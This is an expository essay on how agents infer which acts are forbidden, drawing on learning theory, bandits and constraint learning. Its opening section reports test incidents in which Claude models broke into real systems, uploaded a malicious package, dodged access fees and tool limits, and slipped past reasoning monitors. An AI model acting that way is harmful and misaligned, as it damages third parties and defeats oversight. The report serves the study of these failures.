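Anthropic describes a related difficulty in a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts that involved internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic did not find until August. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and found no other case as severe.

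### When there is evidence but it changes little

Anthropic had told the models in these tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organizations had noticed the intrusions before hearing about them from others. A model that wrongly believed its targets were simulated would therefore have received no complaint showing that they were real.

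That resembles a self-confirming error, and Anthropic also suggested in its first report in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment. The models had considerable evidence during the tests that the systems were real, and Anthropic concluded that they had interpreted this evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

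The clearest case is Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software while repeatedly saying it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model individual results it had received, without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely than the original to take them as signs of a real system. When the researchers reran the model from various points with stronger hints that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Unlike the cyclist on the road, who has no evidence that could change her mind, this model had plenty. Its stated belief may not have guided its actions, since it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

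Claude Opus 4.7's error was closer to an ordinary false permission. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included attacking it, because the company was reachable from the test network and shared the fictional target's name. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so a clear signal might have prevented some of the harm.

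The lack of a visible penalty explains less of the behavior described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of the milder cases, models got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. These models had already met a restriction, so more penalties of the same kind might only have given them more obstacles to work around.

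A model's biased reasoning can also mislead its enforcer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had written so often that its environment was simulated, the monitors treated it as simulated and found no real harm to report.

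## What the evidence can and cannot identify

An agent can record everything that happens to it for years and still be unable to tell which of two boundaries between permitted and forbidden acts is the right one, because both would produce the same record. Whether it can identify the boundary depends on which acts it takes, what signals it gets back, and whose behavior it can watch.

### Two boundaries with one record

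Let $\theta$ be a candidate boundary. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an act $a_t$ and observes a signal $y_t$, which may be silence. Write $h_{t-1}$ for its record up to that point, $\pi(a\mid h)$ for the probability that its policy picks act $a$ after record $h$, and $q_\theta(y\mid a)$ for the probability of signal $y$ after act $a$ if $\theta$ is the true boundary. The probability of a whole record of $n$ steps is then

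$$P_\theta(h_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\,q_\theta(y_t\mid a_t).$$

Assume that the signal after an act depends only on whether that act is permitted. Now take two boundaries, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that differ only on acts the agent never takes. They agree on every act in the record, so the signal probabilities are equal at every step. The policy terms are equal too, because the agent can't see the boundary and chooses its acts from its record alone. Every record is therefore equally likely under both boundaries, and by Bayes' rule

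$$\frac{P(\theta\mid h_n)}{P(\theta'\mid h_n)}=\frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta')}\quad\text{for every } n.$$

The odds between the two boundaries never change. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the policy is or how reliable the signals are.

An agent's belief about an untried act can still change if the agent expects that act to have the same status as one it has tried. Suppose a cyclist thinks there is a 40% chance that her town allows both walking on the lawn and cycling in the park, a 40% chance that it forbids both, and a 10% chance of each mixed case. She walks across the lawn, and a warden tells her that this is fine. Her probability that cycling is forbidden drops from 50% to 20%. But the odds between the two remaining possibilities, "both allowed" and "only cycling forbidden", are still 4 to 1. Her belief about cycling changed because she assumed that towns tend to treat the two acts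 alike, and she can't test that assumption by walking on the lawn.

### When experience settles the question

If two boundaries disagree on an act $a$, and the act's signals have different probabilities under each, then every use of the act provides some evidence. If $\theta$ is the true boundary, each use raises the log odds in its favor by a positive average amount $K_a$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in Esponda and Pouzo's theory. By the law of large numbers, the total increase after $N$ uses is close to $N K_a$, so the probability of the false boundary goes to zero as $N$ grows. If the agent stops after finitely many uses, and every signal it saw was possible under both boundaries, the odds remain finite.

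With finitely many candidates and noisy signals, experience therefore identifies the boundary only if every two candidates differ on some act that the agent takes infinitely often and that returns an informative signal. A signal that is possible under only one of the boundaries can identify that boundary at once. The alarm in the earlier example, which was right nine times in ten, multiplies the odds in favor of the truth by about 5.8 in a typical use. One quiet ride past wardens who stop 2% of violators multiplies them by only 1.02.

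This condition is hard for a law-abiding agent to meet. If any division of $m$ acts into permitted and forbidden is possible, there are $2^m$ candidate boundaries, and for each act, some pairs of boundaries differ only on that act. To learn the whole boundary from its own experience, the agent would have to keep taking every act, including the forbidden ones.

An agent that stays within the rules can rule out stricter rules but not looser ones. Suppose the speed limit on a road is 50 km/h. A driver who regularly does 50 without a fine will eventually rule out any lower limit that the police would have enforced. She will not rule out a limit of 60, because a driver who never exceeds 50 would have the same experience under either limit.

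### Learning from permitted examples alone

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner in roughly this driver's position to model how people might learn a language from correct sentences without anyone pointing out incorrect ones. *Language Generation* (2025) gives the standard definition. A collection of languages is identifiable in the limit if some learning algorithm, given an endless stream of examples from any language in the collection, eventually settles on a correct description of that language. The stream must eventually include every sentence of the language. The definition also applies to sets of permitted acts in place of languages.

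A speed limit example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose a road has either no limit or a limit of some whole number of kilometers per hour, and the learner watches drivers who never break the law. If the learner always guesses that the limit is the fastest speed it has seen, it will eventually be right on any road with a limit, but it will keep changing its guess forever on a road without one.

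No other learner can do better on all these roads. Suppose one could, and it sees only drivers at 1 km/h until it guesses a limit of 1. It must eventually guess this, because it would see nothing else on a road with that limit. It then sees drivers at 2 km/h until it guesses 2, and so on. If it always reaches the next guess, it eventually sees every speed, as it could on a road without a limit. But it changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on "no limit".

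If the learner could also see which speeds drew fines, it could list all the candidate rules and always guess the first one that fits, which would eventually be the right one. Allowing the learner two guesses also solves the problem on this road, because either "the fastest speed seen" or "no limit" will eventually be right. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies this kind of relaxation in general.

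Gold's negative result applies to much more than roads. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026), identification is impossible even for the regular languages, a relatively simple class. But an agent may not need to know the whole boundary to respect it. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proposed an easier task called generation in the limit, in which everything new the learner produces after some point must belong to the language. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes this as changing the goal from equality to containment. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes that, from the same stream of examples, identification is possible only for highly restricted families of languages, while generation is possible for every countable family.

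An agent learning rules can therefore eventually stop breaking them and still find new things to do, without knowing exactly what they forbid. The guarantee holds even if the agent never uses most of what is permitted, so the agent may still hold many false prohibitions. It can also take a very long time to stop breaking the rules. For a finite collection of languages, some fixed number of examples is always enough, but *Language Generation* proves that no computable formula bounds this number for finite collections of context-free languages, the class that includes most programming-language grammars.

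### Apple tasting and selective labels

Gold's learner only watches. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) analyzes a learner that acts but gets one-sided feedback. It accepts or rejects each item and finds out whether it was right only if it accepted, just as one has to bite into an apple to learn whether it is good. Applied to rules, accepting an item means performing an act, and a bad apple is a forbidden act. Biting into a bad apple and leaving a good one each count as one mistake.

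Suppose a market has 100 varieties with 100 apples each, and either all the apples are bad or exactly one variety is good. A learner that tastes one apple of each variety makes at most 100 mistakes. A learner that skips a variety sees the same results whether that variety is good or bad, and if it is good, the learner wrongly rejects 100 good apples. No fixed plan can therefore guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes. If the seller also told the learner whether each rejected apple was good, the learner could make at most one mistake.

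If instead either all the apples are good or exactly one variety is bad, a learner that eats everything until it finds a bad apple makes at most one mistake. A rare exception to a general permission is easy to find because the learner encounters it in the normal course of acting, whereas finding a rare exception to a general prohibition requires breaking many real prohibitions first. Counting mistakes often understates this difference, because a violation is usually worse than a missed opportunity.

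*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner who chooses the order of the items, like a company that decides which job applicants to interview. The paper proves that if one of the learner's candidate rules is correct, the worst-case number of mistakes over $n$ items follows one of four patterns. It stays below a constant, grows without limit but no faster than the logarithm of $n$, grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, or grows in proportion to $n$. The market with at most one good variety belongs to the $\sqrt{n}$ case.

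When an opponent chooses the order, as in Raman, Subedi and colleagues' *Apple Tasting* (2023), the logarithmic case disappears, and some easy problems become impossible to learn. A driver who tries higher and higher speeds makes one mistake before she knows the limit to within one step. An opponent who picks the speeds can make her wrong in a fixed share of all rounds by choosing speeds close to where the limit might be. Most early methods for apple tasting decided at random when to taste, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) shows that a fixed procedure can learn whatever a random one can, again if one of the candidate rules is correct. An agent whose designers won't let it test rules at random could still follow a schedule of tests.

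When the same gap in the data arises from decisions about other people, it is called selective labels. A court that jails defendants before trial never learns whether they would have committed another crime if released. Its records therefore contain outcomes only for people whom some judge considered safe enough to release, and a statistical model trained on those records has no direct evidence about anyone else. Disagreement among judges helps, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have detained, but the data still contain no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain.

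### How people fill the silence

Most lists of rules leave out most acts, so anyone who learns from a list needs a default for the acts it doesn't mention. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, distinguish two. Natural liberty permits whatever the rules don't forbid, while residual prohibition forbids whatever they don't permit.

In experiments, people who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, and people who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. One participant, given rules that never mentioned a green barn, reasoned that mice could go in, "so until expressed it is allowed". The evidence is stronger for natural liberty. In the first two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, only the groups that had learned prohibitions differed significantly from chance. In a later study with 93 participants, people who learned prohibitions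 and people who learned permissions gave clearly different answers, and those who learned both kinds of rule leaned toward liberty.

These inferences are reasonable if whoever wrote the list meant it to be helpful. Suppose a teacher mentions each prohibition with probability $m$ and never lists permissions. The teacher's silence about an act then multiplies the odds that it is forbidden by $1-m$. If the teacher lists only permissions, each with probability $m$, silence multiplies those odds by $1/(1-m)$. With even starting odds and $m=0.9$, an unmentioned act has a 9% chance of being forbidden if the teacher lists prohibitions and a 91% chance if the teacher lists permissions.

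For an act that the teacher never considered, such as riding an electric scooter in a park whose sign dates from 1950, $m$ is zero and silence is not evidence. The default is then only a starting belief, but it determines whether the agent ever tries the act. Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies because it lets people explore new circumstances. That advantage depends on someone noticing when the exploration does harm. Adults seem to partly allow for this, since they are less ready to assume liberty when an act might hurt someone.

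### What a detour reveals

If a cyclist sees a neighbor who knows the rule take the long way around the park every day, the neighbor's detours give her better evidence about the rule than her own do. The policy terms in the formula for the probability of a record canceled because the agent's choices didn't depend on the true boundary. An informed neighbor's choices do depend on it, so the neighbor's policy terms don't cancel.

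Inverse constraint learning is the task of working out rules from such behavior. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants and sees how the demonstrator pursues it. The learner then looks for rewarding behavior that the demonstrator could have chosen but did not, and infers that it is probably forbidden.

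Suppose a demonstrator on a three-by-three grid moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and always takes the shortest permitted route. It has to get from C1 to C3. The direct route through C2 takes two steps, but the demonstrator goes through B1, B2 and B3, which takes four.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **B** | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
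| **C** | Start | Forbidden | Goal |

C2 must be forbidden, because otherwise the demonstrator would have gone through it. The cells along the route must be permitted. But any route through row A would take at least six steps, so the demonstrator had no reason to go there whatever the rules were. Each of the three cells in that row may be permitted or forbidden, which leaves eight possible boundaries that all predict this route. If the learner started with a 10% probability that each cell was forbidden, it is now certain that C2 is forbidden, but its probability for each cell in row A is still 10% and would stay there however many times the demonstrator repeated the trip.

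*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem as essentially ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a unique answer. A trivial solution is to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, which here rules out all of row A. A common alternative is the minimal-constraint assumption, under which the learner forbids only what it needs to explain the behavior. On this grid, it would forbid only C2.

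The trivial solution amounts to residual prohibition, and the minimal solution to natural liberty. Neither follows from the demonstration. If the learner later has a reason to enter A2, it will stay out under the trivial solution even if the cell is open, and go in under the minimal solution even if the cell is closed.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests a third approach for the related problem of learning what someone wants. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the data and chooses the option whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose that entering A2 gains 1 if it is permitted and loses 10 if it is forbidden. The worst case is a loss of 10 for entering and a missed gain of 1 for staying out, so the learner stays out. This limits the damage, but it can keep a false prohibition in place permanently because it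 ignores how unlikely a ban may be.

### Rules are visible only where they bind

In the grid, the learner knew that the demonstrator wanted the shortest route. A learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's goal can confuse a rule with a preference. For example, the neighbor who avoids the park may take the road because they like the bakery there, not because the park is forbidden.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives a very small example. A demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions, and a rule limits the second to at most 75% of its choices. The demonstrator favors the action with the higher reward but also values some variety. If the second action's reward is $d$ higher than the first's, then without the rule the demonstrator would take the second with probability $e^d/(1+e^d)$. For $d=2$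 this is 88%, so the rule reduces it to 75%. The same happens for any $d$ above $\log 3$ (about 1.1), so an observer who knows the rule can find only a lower bound on $d$.

The uncertainty matters if the rule changes. If someone lifts the cap, a demonstrator with $d=1.1$ stays at 75%, while one with $d=5$ rises to 99%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, under some technical conditions, that a learner's inferred rewards carry over to new surroundings and all possible caps only if they match the true rewards up to a constant.

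In the same example, an observer who knows the payoffs can sometimes infer the cap. With $d=2$, the observer expects the demonstrator to choose the second action 88% of the time, sees 75%, and can infer the cap exactly. With $d=1$, the demonstrator would choose that action only 73% of the time anyway, so its behavior is the same whether the cap is 75%, 90% or nonexistent. If the observer knows neither the payoffs nor the cap, a rate of 75% could come from a cap or from a demonstrator with $d=\log 3$ and no cap.

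Recent work gives general versions of this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can tell apart two sets of rewards that lead to the same behavior if it uses only that behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, two kinds of change to the rewards leave the best behavior the same. The first is an adjustment that cancels out over a whole route, such as a bonus for entering a cell and an equal penalty for leaving it. The second is a change to the rewards for events that the best policy has no chance of reaching, which corresponds to row A of the grid.

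A learner can also mistake a ban for a penalty. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route earns 10 and a longer one earns 9, but the demonstrator always takes the longer one. This could be because the short route passes through a forbidden place, or because passing through that place carries a penalty of 1.5. Suppose that elsewhere the longer route earns only 8. A learner that inferred a ban still takes the longer route, but a learner that inferred a penalty takes the short one for 8.5 and, if there is a ban, violates it.

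Even when the learner knows the demonstrator's goals, it may misidentify what is forbidden. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must not hit a tree. A careful driver avoids the tree and every situation in which hitting it has become unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same whether the driver is forbidden only to hit the tree or also to enter any of these situations, so safe demonstrations can't show which is the actual constraint.

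The difference matters when the learner drives another vehicle. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can slow down by 8 meters per second every second needs 25 meters to stop, so a safe driver at that speed always stays at least 25 meters from the tree. A learner that adopts this distance as the rule will crash if its own brakes are half as strong, because it needs 50 meters to stop. If its brakes are stronger, it will avoid places where it could safely go.

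### Demonstrations of different tasks

A demonstrator that needs to get from A1 to A3 would resolve most of the uncertainty on the grid, because it has a reason to enter A2. If it goes straight along the top row, all three cells are permitted, and if it detours through row B, A2 is forbidden.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proposed learning a single constraint that holds across several tasks. Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for each step it took through one, and the demonstrators knew where the walls were. A learner that saw one task inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten didn't work either. A learner that fitted one constraint to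 all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

Full identification takes far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues state a sufficient condition that requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 36 on the nine-cell grid with four moves. The constraint must restrict every expert, and no expert policy may be a mixture of the others. The condition as stated is still not quite enough, because any constraint that gives all the demonstrated policies the same total cost passes their test, including one that assigns the same cost to every move.

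They consider identification too strong a goal. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the learner needs to be right only about places where such tasks might take it. They prove that the number of tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee covers average performance on tasks of the same kind, so it would not protect a robot given an errand unlike any it had seen. Some algorithms choose which demonstrations to request instead of depending on luck.

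### An agent that learns from its own past

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator knows the boundary. Suppose instead that the demonstrator is an earlier version of the agent, which detoured around C2 because it wrongly believed the cell was forbidden. A successor that studies the record will infer that C2 is forbidden, which matches its predecessor's belief but tells it nothing about the actual boundary. Records from ten different tasks would only help it reproduce the same mistaken beliefs more accurately.

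The predecessor's choices depended only on its record and its starting beliefs, so they are equally likely under any two boundaries that would have produced the same signals. The policy terms therefore cancel again when we compare the probability of the record under each boundary. A successor that treats the predecessor's choices as evidence about the boundary counts the same observation more than once.

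In the alarm example, the predecessor started with a 5% belief that an act was forbidden, moved to 32% after hearing one alarm, and stopped doing it. A successor that starts at 5% and reads about the alarm should also move to 32%. But suppose it assumes that its predecessor knew the rule, and that an informed agent would use a permitted act nine times in ten and never use a forbidden one. Each recorded abstention then multiplies the successor's odds of a ban by 10. Its belief rises to 83% after one abstention and 98% after two, although nobody has observed anything since the alarm. If the successor then abstains too, the next version inherits an even longer record of apparent expert agreement.

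If the record of the alarm has been lost, the predecessor's behavior can still provide some evidence about whether the act is forbidden. An agent in that example always stops eventually if the act is forbidden and stops with probability 1/9 if it is permitted. Learning that the predecessor stopped therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 9, as much as the alarm did. The successor should make that adjustment only once, however many abstentions follow.

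## Testing a believed boundary on purpose

An agent that has stopped performing an act can get new evidence about whether the act is forbidden by deliberately performing it again. Whether it should do so depends on how valuable the answer is and how many violations it takes to get it.

### What one retest is worth

The agent in the alarm example gains 1 from a permitted use and loses 10 from a forbidden one. After one alarm it puts the chance of a ban at 9/28 and stops. One more use would have an expected payoff of

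$$\frac{19}{28}\times 1-\frac{9}{28}\times 10=-\frac{71}{28}\approx-2.54.$$

The alarm stays silent on that use with probability 18/28, or 0.643. If it does, the agent's belief returns to 5%, and each further use gains 0.45 on average. A retest followed by $n$ more uses is therefore worth about $-2.54+0.643\times0.45\,n$, which is positive when $n$ is at least nine.

This assumes that an agent ignores all later alarms once it resumes. If it instead stops again whenever its belief rises back to 32%, it avoids some of the losses, and six further uses are enough.

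Of the thousand agents considered earlier, about 156 had stopped, 106 of them wrongly. If all 156 retest on these terms, about 84 of the 106 permanently resume the permitted act. The 50 who were right to stop commit about 56 more violations in total, or two for every three permitted acts recovered.

If a forbidden use loses 1,000 instead of 10, the retest has an expected payoff of −321. One silent result lowers the believed chance of a ban to 5%, but the next use still loses 49 on average. A use has a positive expected payoff only when the chance of a ban is below 0.1%, which takes three silent results in a row. An agent willing to accept the expected losses on all three tests needs about 665 further uses to come out ahead, compared with six when the loss was 10. If a loss of 1,000 would end the agent's career, the agent may have no further uses in which to recover the expected losses.

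### Rules for when to test

Planning every test this way takes a lot of work when there are many acts, so bandit theorists have developed simpler rules. They usually judge a rule by its regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the better option. The comparison below starts just after the first alarm, with a loss of 10 per violation and one chance per period to use the act.

The simplest rule is to test at random. Suppose the agent performs the act in 5% of periods regardless of what it believes. If the act is permitted, the first test comes after 20 periods on average and will probably lead the agent to resume the act. If the act is forbidden, the agent commits about 50 violations in 1,000 periods and 500 in 10,000, because it keeps testing at the same rate long after the answer is clear.

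The survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that regret grows in proportion to time if the rate of random trials is constant, but only logarithmically if the rate falls suitably. An agent that tests with probability $1/t$ in period $t$ commits about 8 violations in 1,000 periods and 10 in 10,000. The best rate of decline depends on how much worse the bad option is. A second survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), warns that performance degrades quickly if the designer misjudges that difference.

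A second rule is optimism. The agent does whatever is best under the most favorable account of the world that is still plausible given its data. In the alarm example, the agent compares how likely its record is if the act is forbidden with how likely it is if the act is permitted. Each alarm multiplies this ratio by nine, and each silence divides it by nine. Suppose the agent treats "permitted" as plausible in period $t$ as long as the ratio is no greater than $t$. After one alarm the ratio is 9, so the agent waits until period 9 and then acts. If the act is permitted, it will probably hear nothing and carry on. If the act is forbidden, the ratio reaches 81 after 1.25 uses on average, and the agent stays away until period 81. It tests the act again then, and at periods 729 and 6,561. That makes 3.75 violations on average in 1,000 periods and 5 in 10,000.

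Under Thompson sampling, the random-draw method that Leike and colleagues analyzed for universal agents, the agent has a 68% chance of performing the act after one alarm, 19% after two and 2.5% after three. If the act is forbidden, the agent commits about 5 violations over 1,000 periods and about 6 over 10,000 periods.

Neither optimism nor Thompson sampling, in these forms, accounts for the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, Thompson sampling would still use the act with probability 68% right after the alarm. Neither rule accounts for whether a test will reveal anything, either. If somebody had disconnected the alarm, the agent's belief would stay at 32%, and Thompson sampling would keep using the act in 68% of periods forever. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) says that the method "avoids probing where feedback would not be helpful". The method does avoid options that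 have no chance of being best, but it can keep choosing options that return no signal.

The fourth rule puts a price on information. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose the mix of acts that minimizes

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{bits of information gained about the best act}}.$$

After one alarm, using the act has an expected regret of $10\times 9/28$, or 3.21, and gives 0.47 bits of information about whether it is forbidden. Abstaining has an expected regret of 19/28, or 0.68, and gives no information. The ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is lowest if the agent uses the act with probability 19/71, or 27%. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 10, that probability falls to 0.2%, or about one test in 470 periods. If the alarm is disconnected, a test gives no information, so the agent has no reason to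 run one.

| Rule | Violations in 1,000 periods if the act is forbidden | Violations in 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests in 5% of periods | About 50 | About 500 |
| Random tests with probability $1/t$ | About 8 | About 10 |
| Optimism | About 4 | 5 |
| Thompson sampling | About 5 | About 6 |
| Information-directed sampling | About 4 | About 5 |

Under every rule in the table, an agent whose act is permitted eventually goes back to using it permanently. The last three rules differ little here because the example offers only one source of information. Suppose the agent could also pay a small fee to ask someone who knows whether the act is banned. An agent using Thompson sampling would never pay, since asking is not the best act whether or not there is a ban, but one using information-directed sampling would pay if the fee were low enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit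 by Bit* (2021), information-directed sampling often outperforms Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically, in environments that reward deliberate information-seeking.

*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) presents a method for language-model agents that also chooses by expected information. An agent attempts the same task eight times, and the method finds points where the attempts diverged. It ranks these points by how much information the chosen action carries about how the attempt ended, then spends a limited amount of expert advice on the highest-ranked. This raised accuracy in all 16 settings tested, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. But the ranking counts only actions that the agent took in at least two of the eight attempts. It would include an action that the agent takes a tenth of the time in only 19% of cases, and would never include one that the agent always avoids because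 it believes the action is forbidden.

### Violations as the price of knowledge

If the act is forbidden, the violations in the table keep accumulating, however slowly. A 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins shows that this is unavoidable for any rule that does well in both cases.

Suppose the agent quits for good once alarms outnumber silences by $k$. If the act is permitted, the agent quits by mistake with probability $1/9^k$, and so misses up to $n/9^k$ permitted acts on average over $n$ periods. To keep that loss from growing with $n$, the agent has to raise $k$ roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. If the act is forbidden, each increase of 1 in $k$ adds 1.25 violations on average.

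For large $n$, the theorem's minimum number of violations is $\ln n$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the alarm's behavior with a ban and without one. The divergence here is 1.76, which gives a minimum of about 3.9 violations in 1,000 periods and 5.2 in 10,000. Optimism, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling all come close to this minimum.

The losses from testing fall almost entirely on agents whose act really is forbidden. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, consider a company that decides every week whether to buy a new form of advertising. Not buying has a known return of zero, and buying has an unknown average return $\theta$. Under their optimistic algorithm, total regret stays finite if advertising pays, because the company learns more about it each time it makes the right choice. If advertising loses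 money, the right choice is not to buy, and the company learns nothing from that. It has to buy again from time to time to check, so its regret over $n$ weeks grows like $\log n/|\theta|$.

In some problems, taking the best action also reveals whether the others are worse, so testing them forever is wasteful. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) points out that algorithms with forced sampling keep trying every option indefinitely, even in problems where total regret could stay bounded.

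An agent can also cap its violations if it accepts some permanent mistakes. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, count how often a learner uses unsafe machines while identifying them. If safe machines never fail, the learner can discard any machine at its first failure without losing a safe one. It then uses each unsafe machine $1/f$ times on average, where $f$ is that machine's failure rate.

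If safe machines fail occasionally, Castellano and colleagues use a one-sided version of a classic statistical test. For each machine, the learner tracks how much better its record fits a machine at the edge of being unsafe than one that is clearly safe. Once this ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, it discards the machine for good. The test never certifies a machine as safe, so evidence can still count against it later. A clearly safe machine has at most a probability $\alpha$ of being discarded, and the expected number of uses of each unsafe machine is at most

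$$1+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of machine. In one of their simulated settings, a machine that works 90% of the time or less is unsafe and one that works at least 95% of the time is clearly safe. With $\alpha=0.1$ the bound is about 112 uses of each unsafe machine, and with $\alpha=0.01$ it is about 224. Cutting the share of safe machines lost from 10% to 1% thus doubles the price in unsafe uses.

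A sequel, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), also bounds how long the process takes. Suppose 10 of 100 acts are forbidden, each violation has at least a 50% chance of producing a signal, and permitted acts never produce one. On average, a learner that picks at random among the acts it has not discarded finds all ten within about 450 rounds and commits at most 20 violations, including those that produce no signal.

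If an agent learns nothing by abstaining, it cannot have both a finite limit on its violations and an assurance that it will eventually correct every false prohibition. The one-sided test guarantees the finite limit, and the rules in the table guarantee eventual correction.

Generalizing from one act to another can reduce the number of mistakes, but only so far. *Apple Tasting* shows that a learner told the right answer for every item makes, in the worst case, either a bounded number of mistakes or a number proportional to $n$, the number of items. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ only when feedback is one-sided. Devale and colleagues prove that if none of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right, even a learner that chooses the order of the items makes more mistakes than the best candidate rule would, and the excess is either about $\sqrt{n}$ or proportional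 to $n$.

### TRACE: testing a rule before adopting it

The rules above repair a belief that the agent already acts on, but an agent can also test a belief before adopting it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents an algorithm called TRACE that does this for feedback in words. When a user rejects a movie recommendation with "I wanted something from the 90s", TRACE treats the requirement as a proposal until it has passed a test. If the agent instead obeyed the requirement immediately and had misread the reply, it would exclude good movies for the rest of the session.

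The algorithm keeps a set of adopted constraints, empty at first, and a list of constraints that feedback has named. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a candidate constraint from the list or, if the list has nothing new, at random from all candidates.
2. Add it provisionally to the adopted set. If no action satisfies the enlarged set, drop the candidate.
3. Choose an action that satisfies the enlarged set, and read the feedback. Repeat this up to a fixed number of times, 15 by default.
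4. If any feedback contradicts the enlarged set, reject the candidate at once. If none does, adopt it.

A complaint about something else does not count as a contradiction. If the agent is testing "comedy" and the user asks for something from the 90s, the agent adds the decade to the list and continues the test. In one recorded run, the user wanted sports TV shows from the 1980s. TRACE first tried "movie" and rejected it after one reply, which also revealed the decade and the genre. It then tested and adopted the three true constraints in turn, for a total of 46 rounds.

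#### What the guarantees require

Li and colleagues prove two bounds on how many candidates the algorithm has to test before every action it allows satisfies all the true constraints. With $H$ candidates, $K$ true constraints and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, blind search needs about $H\log(2K/\delta)$ tests. If a contradiction also reveals a missing true constraint with probability at least $p$, then $(64/p)(K+\log(4/\delta))$ tests are enough for any number of candidates.

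Because of the constant 64, the second bound is smaller than the first only for long lists of candidates. With three true constraints, $\delta=0.05$ and $p=1$, the second bound is 473 tests, and the list must have at least 99 candidates for the first to exceed it. In practice, feedback that names constraints helps with much shorter lists. In a code-guessing game with 60 candidates, TRACE succeeded in 99% of runs and averaged 18 tests with named constraints, compared with 74% and 51 tests without names.

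Both bounds assume that feedback never contradicts a set of constraints that still allows a best action. The alarm in the earlier example would break this assumption. If one reply in ten were a false contradiction, a true constraint would survive 15 rounds only 21% of the time.

They also assume that a set that excludes every best action will eventually draw a contradiction. This is plausible for a user who sees the wrong movies and complains, but it fails for the cyclist. If she tests "the park is closed to bicycles" by obeying it, she takes the road, and nobody tells her that she didn't need to. After fifteen rides on the road without an objection, TRACE would adopt the false prohibition. The algorithm can detect a mistaken rule only where somebody objects to unnecessary obedience.

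The second bound also assumes that feedback never names a false constraint and that every false candidate by itself rules out all the best actions. A wrong decade rules them all out, because a movie has only one decade. But an unnecessary ban often leaves some of them available. Someone who wants any good comedy loses little if the agent wrongly excludes comedies from the 1970s. TRACE can adopt such a ban even when its detector works perfectly, because its goal is to find an acceptable action, not to learn the whole boundary.

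#### How it performed

In the movie task, Li and colleagues compared TRACE with several ways of prompting Qwen3-4B, a small language model, across 100 simulated users. With a limit of 20 recommendation lists per user, TRACE's final list satisfied 73% of users, compared with at most 42% for any of the prompting methods. With a limit of 60 lists, the figures were 86% and at most 48%.

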